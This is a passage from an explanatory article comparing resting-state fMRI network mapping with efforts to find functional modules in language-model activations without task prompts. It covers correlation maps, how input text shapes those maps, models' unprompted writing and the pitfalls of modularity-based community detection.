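# Resting-state brain mapping as a model for finding functional modules in AI activations without task prompts

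## Mapping brain networks without a task, and the proposal to map language models the same way

Resting-state functional magnetic resonance imaging (resting-state fMRI) is a method for finding networks in the human brain from recordings of people who are not performing a task. A volunteer lies in a scanner for several minutes, and researchers then search the recording for sets of regions whose activity rises and falls together, called resting-state networks. The method dates back to a 1995 experiment. In *The history and future of resting-state functional magnetic resonance imaging*, Biswal and Uddin (2025) put the number of publications since then at more than 25,000.

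Since 2025 a few research groups have tried the same analysis on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They record a model's internal values while it processes ordinary text and look for parts that vary together. They hope to find functional modules, which are groups of parts that act together and contribute distinctly to the model's behaviour. The brain method is attractive because nobody has to decide beforehand which behaviours to look for.

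### What fMRI measures, and mapping with a task

An fMRI scanner measures neural activity indirectly, through a change in the blood. When the neurons in a region become more active, blood flow there rises much more than oxygen consumption. *A default mode of brain function* (Raichle, MacLeod and colleagues, 2001) explains that the blood leaving the region therefore carries more oxygen than before. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, has slightly different magnetic properties with and without it, and the scanner detects this difference as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The signal follows neural activity by a few seconds.

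The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks of tissue a few millimetres on each side. One voxel can represent about a million brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*. The scanner takes repeated images, so each voxel has a time series with one value per image. A complete scan is therefore a table with one row per image and one column per voxel.

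The older way to read this table starts from a task. Suppose an experimenter wants to find the regions that control the fingers. Volunteers tap their fingers for half a minute, keep still for half a minute, and repeat. The experimenter writes down the signal r(t) that a region involved in tapping ought to produce, and fits it to each voxel in turn:

y(t) = βr(t) + c + e(t)

Here y(t) is the voxel's measured signal, c is a constant, and e(t) is the residual. A voxel counts as activated if β is reliably greater than zero. Activation is always relative to a control condition. Here it means "more active during tapping than during stillness", and a different control could give a different map. The procedure also requires r(t) in advance. *Human brain functional areas of unitary pooled activity discovered with fMRI* gives this as a reason the approach fails when people behave naturally and nobody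 knows what time course to expect.

### The motor cortex at rest, and the networks found since

Biswal, Yetkin and colleagues (1995), in *Functional connectivity in the motor cortex of resting human brain*, first mapped which parts of the sensorimotor cortex were active when volunteers moved their hands. This cortex is the strip of brain that handles movement and touch. The researchers then recorded the brain at rest for a little over two minutes, taking 512 images, one every 250 milliseconds. Slow fluctuations, below 0.1 hertz, were strongly correlated within the regions that the hand movements had identified. They were also correlated with the signal in several other regions associated with movement.

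*History of Functional Connectivity*, part of the online fMRI textbook Andy's Brain Book, describes how Biswal made the resting map. He chose a patch of the left motor cortex as a "seed" and correlated its time series with that of every other voxel. The resulting map overlapped heavily with the finger-movement map. The left and right motor cortex were fluctuating together while the hands lay still. Biswal and colleagues took this as a sign of functional connectivity, which means statistical dependence between the activity of two places in the brain and does not imply that a nerve fibre runs directly between them.

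Two minutes of recording contain at most thirteen cycles of a 0.1 hertz fluctuation, which is little data for a correlation, and breathing and heartbeat also affect the BOLD signal. Many researchers at first attributed the fluctuations to noise. The best evidence against this was the overlap with the task map, since there is no obvious reason for noise to follow the outline of the motor system. The founding experiment of task-free mapping therefore still relied on a task twice, to choose the regions and to interpret the result.

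The best-known resting-state network came out of a different puzzle, which was that certain regions became less active whenever people concentrated on something, almost regardless of what it was. Raichle and colleagues considered whether lying quietly might itself be a task that activates these regions, so that they only appear to switch off when the experimenter's task begins. To test this, they needed a measure that did not compare two conditions. They used positron emission tomography, which follows a radioactive tracer, to find what fraction of the available oxygen each region extracts from the blood. Because of the oversupply described above, they defined an activated region as one that extracts a smaller fraction than the brain's average. In two groups of 19 adults resting with their eyes closed, none of the regions in question differed significantly from the average. So these regions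 were at a baseline during rest, and tasks reduced their activity below it. Raichle and colleagues proposed that this baseline reflects an organised "default mode" of brain function.

Michael Greicius and colleagues treated these regions as a network in 2003, when they measured correlations among them in resting people. The phrase "default mode network" dates from their study, according to *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature* (Uddin, Betzel and colleagues, 2023). The network includes the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, the posterior cingulate cortex near the midline further back, and areas of the parietal and temporal lobes at the sides. Uddin and colleagues also discuss a draft taxonomy with five other networks. The visual network is at the back of the head, and the somatomotor network is in the strip that Biswal studied.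 Two networks join frontal and parietal areas; researchers associate one with directing attention and the other with controlling thought and action. The salience network, which includes the insula, seems to respond to events that matter to the person. The number of networks varies between maps. *Resting-state fMRI*, a lecture by Gonzalez-Castillo (2026) at the US National Institute of Mental Health, shows maps that Yeo and colleagues made in 2011 from 1,000 people, with 7 networks in one version and 17 in another. Activity in some networks also appears to fall as activity in others rises, though this finding, from *The human brain is intrinsically organized* (Fox and colleagues, 2005), has been disputed ever since.

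### What there is to record in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic operation is to predict the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is the residual stream. A layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token by itself. The MLP computes

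MLP(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector x, often to four times its length. The nonlinear function σ then suppresses some values and passes others, and W₂ shrinks the result to the original length. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are constants. The values just after σ are the activations of the MLP neurons.

Any of these numbers can serve as the equivalent of a voxel, and researchers have used different ones. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use MLP neurons in the strict sense. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, use the output of the whole MLP, after W₂, though they also call these values neurons. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, a paper from the same group, record the residual stream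 as it leaves a layer. Here, "unit" refers to any of the three.

Recording every unit at every token gives an activation matrix with a row for each token and a column for each unit, the same form as the table from a brain scan. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Liu, Gao and colleagues' choice of units gives 9,216 columns (12 layers with 768 outputs each). A text of 500 tokens gives about as many rows as Biswal had images.

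Interpretability researchers, who study how language models work internally, already have a popular tool that needs no task, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry is called a latent. Researchers try to interpret latents one at a time, whereas resting-state methods look for groups of units.

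### The proposal and the reason for it

Liu, Gao and colleagues proposed treating a model's activations as if they were fMRI signals. They ran GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B on news articles, encyclopedia entries, mathematical problems and computer code. They then applied independent component analysis (ICA) to the recorded activations. ICA, a standard tool of resting-state research, splits mixed signals into sources that are as statistically independent as possible. They derived ten template groups of units from 100 samples of each kind of text, then analysed another 100 samples one by one and counted how often a group matched a template. A group and a template matched if the units they shared made up more than a fifth of all the units in either group.

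In GPT-2, nearly every template reappeared in all four kinds of text. In Qwen, one template did so reliably, with 55 to 73 matches in each kind of text, while most of the others appeared rarely or in only one kind. In ChatGLM, the largest of the three models, 34 of the 40 counts were zero. The threshold for a match looks lenient, but chance would rarely meet it, because two groups of 30 units drawn at random from 9,216 would usually share none. A greater concern is that one GPT-2 template had 208 matches in encyclopedia text, more than the number of samples, so several supposedly separate groups from a single text must have matched the same template. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their work more finely and that ten groups are too few to show it. This may be right, but it is an assumption, which could be tested by splitting longer texts into more components.

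In the same line of work, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses the groups to decide which neurons to keep when shrinking a model, and *FNF* ("functional network fingerprint") uses them to detect whether one model derives from another.

As in neuroscience, the reason to map language models without tasks is that task-based studies find only what researchers thought to test. Interpretability researchers usually pick a behaviour such as addition or subject–verb agreement, write prompts that call for it, and find the units that matter for those prompts. Shilov and colleagues object that such studies implicitly assume the model's computations follow human task categories. They instead ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, linked neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions, and then examined what the linked groups did.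 One group, which researchers would probably not have thought to test for, consists of two neurons in a late layer that lower the probability of the word "fraction". In one sentence, removing them raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74.

Their method resembles resting-state mapping more in motive than in procedure, because it groups neurons by their influence on the output rather than by correlated activity. It also still depended on human choices. Half the main body of text came from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical sources, and the researchers added 500,000 prompts aimed at behaviours they already knew to depend on few neurons. Any behaviour that the text never requires will be missing from the map, but a general body of text still covers a much wider range of behaviours than a list of prompts about addition.

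### Where the two sides correspond

| Brain | Language model | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel | Unit | A voxel pools a million or so cells and has physical neighbours. A unit is one exact number, and its position within a layer has no meaning. |
| BOLD signal | Activation value | The BOLD signal is indirect and late. The activation is the very quantity the model computes with. |
| Scan time | Token position | Time passes at an even rate whatever the person does. Tokens have no duration, and attention can tie each one to any earlier token. |
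| Scanned person | Model | People share one anatomy. Models differ in their number of layers and units, and separately trained models have no unit-by-unit match. |
| Person at rest | Model given task-free input | A resting brain stays active by itself. A model computes nothing until it has input. |

The row on the scanned person causes the most trouble in practice. Brain researchers stack the scans of many people to find what they have in common. Liu, Gao and colleagues instead stacked many texts processed by one model, with texts in place of people. A group that recurs across 100 texts in GPT-2 is more like a network that recurs across 100 scans of the same person, and does not show that other models have the same group. Liu, Ning and colleagues compare model families to separate "neural species" rather than to individuals. In their tests, the best-matched groups in Llama-2-7B and its chat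 version, which share a training history, had a rank correlation of 0.95 across tokens, while independently trained models did not keep such an alignment. A neuroscientist can expect to find the default mode network in the next healthy volunteer, but mapping one model family gives no comparable reason to expect the same groups in another.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for applying this method to language models is an analogy. Neuroscientists found real brain networks in recordings made without a task. A model's activation matrices have the same form as those recordings, so the same analysis should find the model's functional modules. This argument works only if four premises hold for models as well as for brains.

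1. Activity recorded without a task shows stable groups, which reappear in new recordings.
2. The method separates these groups from artefacts, that is, from patterns due to the measurement, to a signal that all units share, or to the analysis itself.
3. The groups have functions, so that behaviour changes in a specific way when a group stops working.
4. Researchers can name those functions correctly.

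The premises can fail separately. For example, head movement recurs from scan to scan, so it can produce a stable pattern that is only an artefact. The template counts of Liu, Gao and colleagues are therefore relevant to the first premise but don't settle the second. The third premise is easier to test in models, because a researcher can switch off any group of units and observe the effect, which is called ablation. Researchers can't do this at will to a volunteer's brain, so Biswal had to rely on the resemblance to a task map instead.

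The fourth premise is doubtful even for the brain. When Uddin and colleagues asked brain-imaging researchers to name pictured networks, the respondents agreed well on only the somatomotor, visual and default networks. The draft taxonomy avoids this problem by naming networks after their location, so the default mode network becomes "medial fronto-parietal". The nearest equivalent to such a name for a group of units in a language model is a list of layer numbers.

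## What counts as rest for a brain, and for a model that is inactive without input

In brain imaging, "rest" usually means that the experimenter sets no task and presents no particular stimulus. A language model can run without a task but not without input, so a recording counts as "task-free" if nobody chose the instructions or the input to bring out a particular behaviour. A person can meet this condition for an hour in a scanner with very little input, but somebody has to pick the text for a model, and that choice affects which units appear to act together.

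### What people do while they rest

Researchers typically tell volunteers in resting-state scans to keep still, stay awake and let their minds wander. In *What goes on in the resting-state?*, Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2015) interrupted volunteers during rest to find out what they were experiencing. They first trained five volunteers to describe a single moment of experience, then scanned each of them in nine 25-minute sessions. A beep sounded at four unpredictable moments in each session, and the volunteer noted what they had been experiencing just before it. Interviewers went through the notes afterwards.

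Of the 36 moments collected from each person, 59% on average involved attention to a sensation. Mental images came up in 35%, inner speech in 29%, thoughts without words or images in 20% and feelings in 8%; one moment could include several of these. In one moment, a man was rubbing the fabric of his writing board with his thumb, and in another, a woman was trying to remember what the film *Alien* calls the tank that Sigourney Weaver lies in. The volunteers varied widely, with mental images in 19% of one person's moments and 67% of another's. Rest in this sense is unconstrained thought mixed with a good deal of sensory input.

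Some resting-state scans also record sleep. *Sleep duration and resting fMRI functional connectivity* cites an analysis of 1,147 people in which about a third had fallen asleep within three minutes, though people who kept their eyes on a fixed point mostly stayed awake. *Dynamic functional MRI markers of drowsiness during sleep onset period* reports that 35 of 41 participants fell asleep at some point during 45-minute scans, and that participants were not fully awake for 67% of the time.

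Differences in what people think about during a resting scan are associated with differences in the correlations between brain regions. *In-scanner thoughts contribute to resting-state functional connectivity* (Gonzalez-Castillo, Spurney and colleagues, 2026) used 469 scans of healthy people who rated their thoughts after each scan. The ratings varied mainly along two dimensions, one for positive thoughts about other people, in images, and one for negative thoughts about the surroundings, in words. The researchers divided most of the scans into two sets according to the ratings and compared the correlations. In one set, 458 connections (0.64% of the total) were stronger and none were weaker. This share is small, but about the same as studies comparing patients with healthy people typically report. The correlations also predicted how much people had thought in images or about their surroundings,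 when tested on people whose scans were not used to fit the prediction.

The ratings are the weak point. Hurlburt and colleagues gave their volunteers a similar questionnaire after an ordinary resting scan, before any training. One woman estimated that she had spent 95% of the time talking to herself. When the researchers later used beeps to sample her experience, she was talking to herself 14% of the time. The two figures come from different scans, but a gap of that size makes it hard to trust an untrained person's summary. The true link between thoughts and connectivity could be stronger than the ratings show, or the measured link could partly reflect how people like to describe themselves.

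Some researchers would rather give up rest altogether. Finn (2021), in *Is it time to put rest to rest?*, grants that studying the brain at rest has been fruitful but sees fundamental limitations in it. The usual alternative is to show every participant the same film. According to *Test–retest reliability of meta analytic networks during naturalistic viewing*, films can make network measures more repeatable than rest does, though the gain depends on the film and on the network. Tagliazucchi (2024), in *Rest assured*, defends rest because people's attention also drifts during tasks, and because a film narrows the range of states the brain passes through, which makes rest better for studying that range. A closely similar disagreement arises for models, with a text in place of the film.

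### Networks that persist in sleep and under anaesthesia

Resting-state networks mostly persist when thinking stops, which suggests they are not simply a by-product of whatever people happen to think about. Laumann and Snyder (2021), in *Brain activity is not only for thinking*, point out that the pattern of correlations stays largely intact in deep sleep and even under anaesthesia. Tasks change it only a little, and it is very similar from one session to the next.

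Laumann and Snyder's most interesting evidence comes from an experiment in their own laboratory, in which healthy people wore a cast on their dominant arm for two weeks. Activity in the left and right motor cortex normally has a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8. Within a few days of casting, this correlation fell by as much as 0.86. Wearing the cast only during the scan had no comparable effect. The correlation evidently depended more on how people had used their arms over the preceding hours or days than on what they were doing or thinking in the scanner. Laumann and Snyder propose that much resting activity serves to consolidate what the brain has learned and to keep its circuits in balance. They call their arguments circumstantial and don't deny that thoughts make some difference.

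"Largely intact" also needs qualification. Demertzi, Kucyi and colleagues (2022), in *Functional network antagonism and consciousness*, review findings that correlations within networks drop considerably in unconscious people but don't vanish, while the negative correlations between networks can become undetectable in deep anaesthesia. *Sleep Neuroimaging and Models of Consciousness* describes the default mode network as less coherent in deep sleep, although ICA still finds it. Input can affect these correlations even under deep anaesthesia. In *Functional diversity of brain networks supports consciousness and verbal intelligence*, anaesthesia weakened correlations within networks when people lay in silence, but when a recorded story was playing, it left those correlations unchanged overall and strengthened the ones between networks.

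A neuroscientist can change the content of a person's thoughts, or remove most of it, and find recognisably the same networks. This is a good reason to believe that the map describes the brain rather than the thoughts. A map of a language model needs a different justification, because the model has no activity of its own that would continue without the content.

### Why some networks are active without input

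A network can keep itself going if its units feed back on one another. Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a simple network of this recurrent kind:

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + g Σⱼ Jᵢⱼrⱼ + Iᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activation of unit i, rⱼ is the firing rate of unit j, and Iᵢ is the external input to unit i. Jᵢⱼ is the randomly drawn strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The constant τ sets the speed of change, and g scales all the connection strengths.

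In a large network with zero input, activity dies away if g is below 1, and every unit settles at its background rate. If g is above 1, the units keep fluctuating in an irregular pattern that never repeats. Abbott and colleagues simulated 1,000 units with g at 1.5, and the fluctuations stopped completely when they switched on a strong, constant input to all the units. When they instead produced fluctuations by feeding noise into a network that had none of its own, the same input didn't reduce them.

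Without input, feedback alone determines a network's activity, so correlations between units must reflect the connections. Abbott and colleagues argue that one can therefore infer the kinds of input a network responds to from its spontaneous activity. Resting-state brain mapping relies on a similar inference.

The inference can't be made for a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A forward pass runs from the tokens through the layers to a prediction, with no loops. If the weights stay fixed, the same tokens produce the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. When the model writes, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next step, which creates a loop through the text. Models store intermediate results between steps to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the tokens. The variation between runs comes from the random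 draw that picks each token from the predicted probabilities.

This affects how to interpret comparisons between "states" of a model. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a neuroscience-inspired measure to activations recorded under different conditions. It finds more organised dynamics during structured reasoning than with repetitive or noisy material, and likens this to the difference between waking and unconscious brains. But the model has the same weights in every condition, so the difference has to come from the text, whereas an anaesthetised brain differs from a waking one in its chemistry even if both hear the same story.

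### Signal correlation and noise correlation

Neuroscientists who record from individual neurons separate correlations that come from the input from those that don't. They present each of several stimuli many times and average each neuron's responses to each stimulus. Two neurons have a high signal correlation if these averages rise and fall together across stimuli, as they would if both neurons responded to vertical lines. The two neurons have a high noise correlation if both tend to respond more than usual on the same presentations of a single stimulus.

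The covariance of two neurons' responses yᵢ and yⱼ is the sum of two corresponding terms, where s is the stimulus and E is an average:

Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = Cov(E[yᵢ|s], E[yⱼ|s]) + E[Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ|s)]

For a language model, let s be the whole text up to and including the current token. Presenting s again gives exactly the same activations, so the last term is zero and all the correlation between units is signal correlation. If s is instead the current token alone, the last term is not zero, because a word like "bank" produces different activations in different sentences, but all of this "noise" comes from the earlier text.

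An ordinary resting scan has no repeated stimulus, so it can't separate the two terms either. Researchers who use these scans assume that most of the correlation arises inside the brain, and evidence from sleep and anaesthesia supports this.

### How the text enters the correlations

The dependence on input is easy to work out for a single linear layer, y = Wx + b. The vector x holds the inputs, y holds the units, W is the matrix of weights and b is a constant. Taking averages gives E[y] = W E[x] + b. Subtracting this from the first equation removes b:

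y − E[y] = W(x − E[x])

The covariance matrix of y is the average of this vector multiplied by its own transpose. The weights are constants, so they can come outside the average:

Cov(y) = E[W(x − E[x])(x − E[x])ᵀWᵀ] = W Cov(x) Wᵀ

The correlations in a map come from the product W Cov(x) Wᵀ, where W is the model's weight matrix and Cov(x), the covariance of the inputs, depends on the text. Many different combinations of weights and text can give the same product. The output covariance, Cov(y), would be proportional to WWᵀ and depend on the weights alone only if the inputs were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

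Suppose a layer has four units and two inputs. Input a measures how French a passage is, and input b how much it has to do with cooking. Units 1 and 2 each copy a, while units 3 and 4 each copy b:

W = [1 0; 1 0; 0 1; 0 1]

The semicolons separate the rows. If both inputs have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is ρ, then W Cov(x) Wᵀ gives a correlation of 1 between units 1 and 2, and also between units 3 and 4. The correlation between units from different pairs is ρ.

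We could run this layer on three collections of text. In the first, recipes make up the same share of the French passages as of the English ones. The second consists of French recipes and English news, and the third of English recipes and French news.

| Text | ρ | Correlation within each pair | Correlation between pairs | Apparent grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes equally common in both languages | 0 | 1 | 0 | Two separate groups |
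| French recipes, English news | near +1 | 1 | near +1 | One group of four |
| English recipes, French news | near −1 | 1 | near −1 | Two opposed groups |

The weights are the same in all three rows. A researcher who had only the middle collection might report a module for French cuisine. A researcher who had only the last collection might report that the model's language system suppresses its cooking system, although the two are not connected. Switching off units 1 and 2 would remove the information about French but not the information about cooking, whichever collection the researcher had used.

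In a real MLP, the covariance after the nonlinear function σ depends on the whole distribution of the inputs, including how often they activate each neuron. Beyond the first layer, x is the output of earlier layers, so Cov(x) reflects the model's own computation as well as the text. The covariance still depends on the text, but that dependence is harder to calculate, and nobody can simply divide the text out of a map made from a full-sized model.

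### Four kinds of task-free input

The candidates for a model's "resting" input differ mainly in the Cov(x) they supply.

Many models place a special start token before every text. Feeding in this token alone can provide a reference value for each unit, but it can't produce a correlation map, even though it seems like the purest form of rest. One token gives one row of the activation matrix, and repeating the run only adds identical rows, so there is no variation to correlate.

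Random tokens do give variation. If a program draws each token independently, the sequence has no topics or grammar, so two units can't correlate merely because French and cooking often appear together in some corpus. This is the closest a researcher can get to uncorrelated inputs, but the components of x are still correlated, because the model represents each token by a vector learned in training and related words tend to have similar vectors. The larger problem is that the model never had to process such strings in training. Units that normally track a sentence's subject, for example, have no subject to track. Random tokens are therefore more useful as a comparison than as the main recording. A group of units that appears with both random tokens and real text probably depends little on the text's subject matter.

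General text, such as encyclopedia articles and web pages, makes the model do the task it was trained for. Liu, Gao and colleagues used it, as does ICA Lens, a more recent application of independent component analysis to language models. Researchers can run the same passages through several models, and others can repeat the recording exactly. However, the composition of the corpus directly affects Cov(x).

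The remaining option is to let the model write its own text from an opening that suggests no topic. Of the four options, this one most resembles mind-wandering. Kwon and Zou have studied in detail what models write under these conditions.

### What models write when nobody gives them a topic

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts, 16,000 from each of 16 models. The models come from four families, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, and have between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters. Each text began with one of 36 openings, six in each of six styles. The openings include "Actually,", "Let's break this down.", "I want to talk about something.", "Shall we explore something?" and "This article presents". One style consists only of punctuation marks. The models continued each opening for up to 4,096 tokens.

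Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the markers that normally separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. With the template, a model given "Let's think step by step." tends to generate a reply asking what the user would like to think through. The opening then functions as a request, which reintroduces a task.

Kwon and Zou also used GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, to label every text by topic. They dropped the 3.8% of texts for which labelling failed or gave no topic. To check for bias, they had models from Anthropic and Google relabel about an eighth of the texts. Each pair of labellers agreed on the topic 72% to 75% of the time, and the differences between model families remained.

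The texts covered many topics, 123 of them with at least 50 texts each, but the most common topics differed by model family. Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's texts and mathematics 24.6%. Together, the two subjects made up 22.7% of Qwen's texts and 19.9% of DeepSeek's, and Llama had the smallest share of technical texts. Llama wrote more often about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen produced so many multiple-choice exam questions that they formed a separate cluster, which Kwon and Zou suspect reflects its training data. Another model rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 27.6% of Llama's.

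These preferences hardly changed when Kwon and Zou randomly split the openings into two halves with the same mix of styles, but they did change with style. Openings such as "This study analyzes" led to more text about medicine and biology, while conversational openings and bare punctuation led mostly to mathematics and programming. Even an opening without a topic gives the model some hint about the type of document.

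Kwon and Zou classed 6.8% of the texts as degenerate, meaning that a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repetition took up at least 5% of the text. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. In more than 96% of the degenerate texts, the repetition continued until the length limit. The repeated phrases were often fragments of chat, such as "let me know", or of exam answers. Some of Llama's repeated phrases were links to social media accounts, and one text contained links to real personal accounts that still worked in January 2026.

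Kwon and Zou analysed the texts, not the activations, but such loops would clearly affect a map. Qwen's loops began after 6,314 characters on average. At about four characters per token, the limit of 4,096 tokens is around 16,000 characters, so the repeated phrase would fill around 60% of such a text. The same few words would repeatedly produce nearly identical rows, and any two units that responded to them would appear tightly coupled. Kwon and Zou cut off the repetition before labelling topics. Someone recording activations would be wise to do the same, much as brain researchers check whether their volunteers have fallen asleep.

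Perhaps the most important result for mapping is that how often a model writes about a topic poorly predicts its ability in that topic. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than any other family, in under 0.2% of its texts, yet Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse on legal benchmarks. The evidence is weak, because they give only this example and no scores, but the result is plausible. A question about law requires the model to use its legal knowledge, whereas a neutral opening shows only which documents the model assigns high probability. If GPT-OSS has a group of units for legal reasoning, a researcher mapping the model from its free writing would have fewer than two texts in a thousand from which to find it.

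Some models trained to act as assistants also predict the next token more confidently when reading their own text than when reading other models' text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20 questions, some its own and some by four other models. The entropy of its next-token predictions, which is low when the model is confident, was lower on its own answers, even without the chat template. They found no such difference in the original version of the model, before assistant training, or in the smallest assistants they tested, which had about 2 billion parameters.

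The difference between a model's own text and another model's text also appears in its activations. Asvin G. and Lindsey averaged the activations at one layer for different levels of token surprise and prediction certainty. The averages formed curves, and the curves for the two kinds of text lay in almost perpendicular directions, even when the format was the same. They looked at only a few such quantities, so most correlations between units may well be the same on both kinds of text, but matching the topics wouldn't guarantee this.

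### How much of a map belongs to the model

A correlation map made from one body of text reflects both the model and the text. Changing the text is the most direct way to separate their effects. In the example with French and cooking, the correlation within each pair stayed at 1 in all three collections because the two units in a pair share their weights. Only the correlation between the pairs changed. A group that stays correlated across very different texts is therefore more likely to reflect the model. Whether two groups look separate, merged or opposed is much more likely to depend on the corpus, so results from a single corpus are not enough to justify reporting it.

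The templates that Liu, Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 do fairly well by this standard, but most of those from Qwen and ChatGLM could be products of a particular kind of text. Even GPT-2's templates might reflect something all four kinds of text share, such as punctuation or very frequent words. Running the model on random tokens with ordinary frequencies would help to test that.

When two models are compared, both should read the same general text. If GPT-OSS and Llama each wrote their own resting text, one would produce mostly code and mathematics and the other far more fiction, so their maps would differ even if their weights were organised in the same way. For a single model, free writing is still worth recording because it includes whatever the model tends to do unprompted, but the map should come with a list of the topics in that writing.

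## Functional connectivity: grouping voxels or units by correlated activity

The simplest way to find networks in an activation matrix is to correlate its columns and look for groups that correlate with one another. Brain researchers have done this since Biswal's experiment, and several teams have now done it with language models. The calculation works on any table of numbers, but it is hard to tell whether the groups are real, because the usual algorithms also produce groups from data that have none.

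### From two time series to a graph

Let x and y be the activity of two voxels, or two units, at times or tokens t. Their Pearson correlation is

r = Σₜ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σₜ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σₜ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over t. The value is 1 if the two signals rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if they move in exact opposition, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The size of the fluctuations makes no difference, so a weakly active voxel can correlate perfectly with a strongly active one.

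A seed map shows the correlation r between one chosen voxel and every other voxel, as in Biswal's map of the motor cortex. A full correlation matrix has a row and a column for every voxel, so it needs no seed. It is also much larger, since n units form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 9,216 units that Liu, Gao and colleagues recorded in GPT-2 form about 42 million pairs.

Many of these correlations are weak, and some differ from zero only by chance, so researchers usually keep only those above a threshold. This turns the matrix into a graph, a set of nodes with links between some of them. The threshold can be a fixed value of r, a fixed share of all links or a fixed number of links per node. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), for example, correlates 4,096 units over 1,000 samples and keeps the 20 strongest links of each unit. Under this rule, even a unit unrelated to the others gets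 20 links. With 1,000 independent samples, about 20 of its correlations would exceed 0.09 in absolute value by chance.

### Modularity, and why a high value proves little

Community detection divides a graph into groups of nodes with many links inside the groups and few between them. The usual score for a division is its modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between nodes i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of node i's links, and m is the total weight of all links. The last factor is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected weight between i and j if links were placed at random but each node kept its total weight. Q is the share of link weight inside groups minus the share expected by chance.

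Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links, six of which lie inside a triangle. Each triangle has half of all the link ends, so random linking would put (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 of the links inside a triangle on average. The modularity is therefore Q = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36.

A ring of 100 nodes, each linked to its two neighbours, has no natural place to cut because every node has the same position as every other. Yet if the ring is cut into ten arcs of ten nodes, 90 of the 100 links fall inside an arc. Only a tenth would be expected to by chance, so Q = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This is more than twice the score of the triangles, although only the triangles have obvious groups.

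The most popular algorithm, Louvain, makes this problem worse because it searches for the division with the highest Q. It starts with every node in its own group, moves nodes one at a time between groups wherever this raises Q, merges each group into a single node and repeats. It finds a positive Q in almost any graph with few links. Q is therefore meaningful only when compared with the Q from a null model, which is comparable data without groups, put through the same steps.

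The choice of null model is not obvious either. A common one rewires the graph at random while leaving each node with the same number of links. This is too weak a test for correlation graphs, which tend to contain more triangles than rewired graphs whatever the data. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and B and C do too, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.28. Another option is to shift each unit's column by a different random number of tokens before calculating the correlations. Each unit keeps its own fluctuations but loses its alignment with the others. Ring-like data would still beat this null model, so it can rule out chance but not a smooth gradient without groups.

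The threshold also affects Q. Suppose units A and B have a correlation of 0.8, C and D have 0.8, B and C have 0.45, and the other three pairs have 0.3. If every surviving link counts equally, the same data give three different results:

| Threshold | Links kept | Best division | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A–B, C–D | {A, B} and {C, D} | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | A–B, B–C, C–D | {A, B} and {C, D} | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | all six | one group of four | 0 |

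Different divisions can also have nearly the same Q. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links GPT-2's attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer, by the channels through which they communicate rather than by correlated activity. Louvain split 133 of the 144 heads into five communities with a Q of 0.283. Over ten runs with different random seeds, Q stayed between 0.264 and 0.285, but agreement with the first division averaged 0.84 and fell as low as 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Even so, all five induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen before, shared a community in every run.

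### Two maps of the brain, and the people behind the averages

Two maps published in 2011 became standard references for brain networks. Yeo, Krienen and colleagues made the first, described in *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, by scanning 1,000 adults aged 18 to 35 in one or two runs of about six minutes each. They correlated activity at each of 18,715 points on the surface of the cortex with activity at 1,175 evenly spaced reference points, then set the strongest 10% of each person's correlations to 1 and the rest to 0. This gave each point a profile of 1s and 0s, which they averaged across people before clustering points with similar profiles. Two points therefore belong to the same network if they correlate with the same parts of the brain, even if their correlation with each other is modest.

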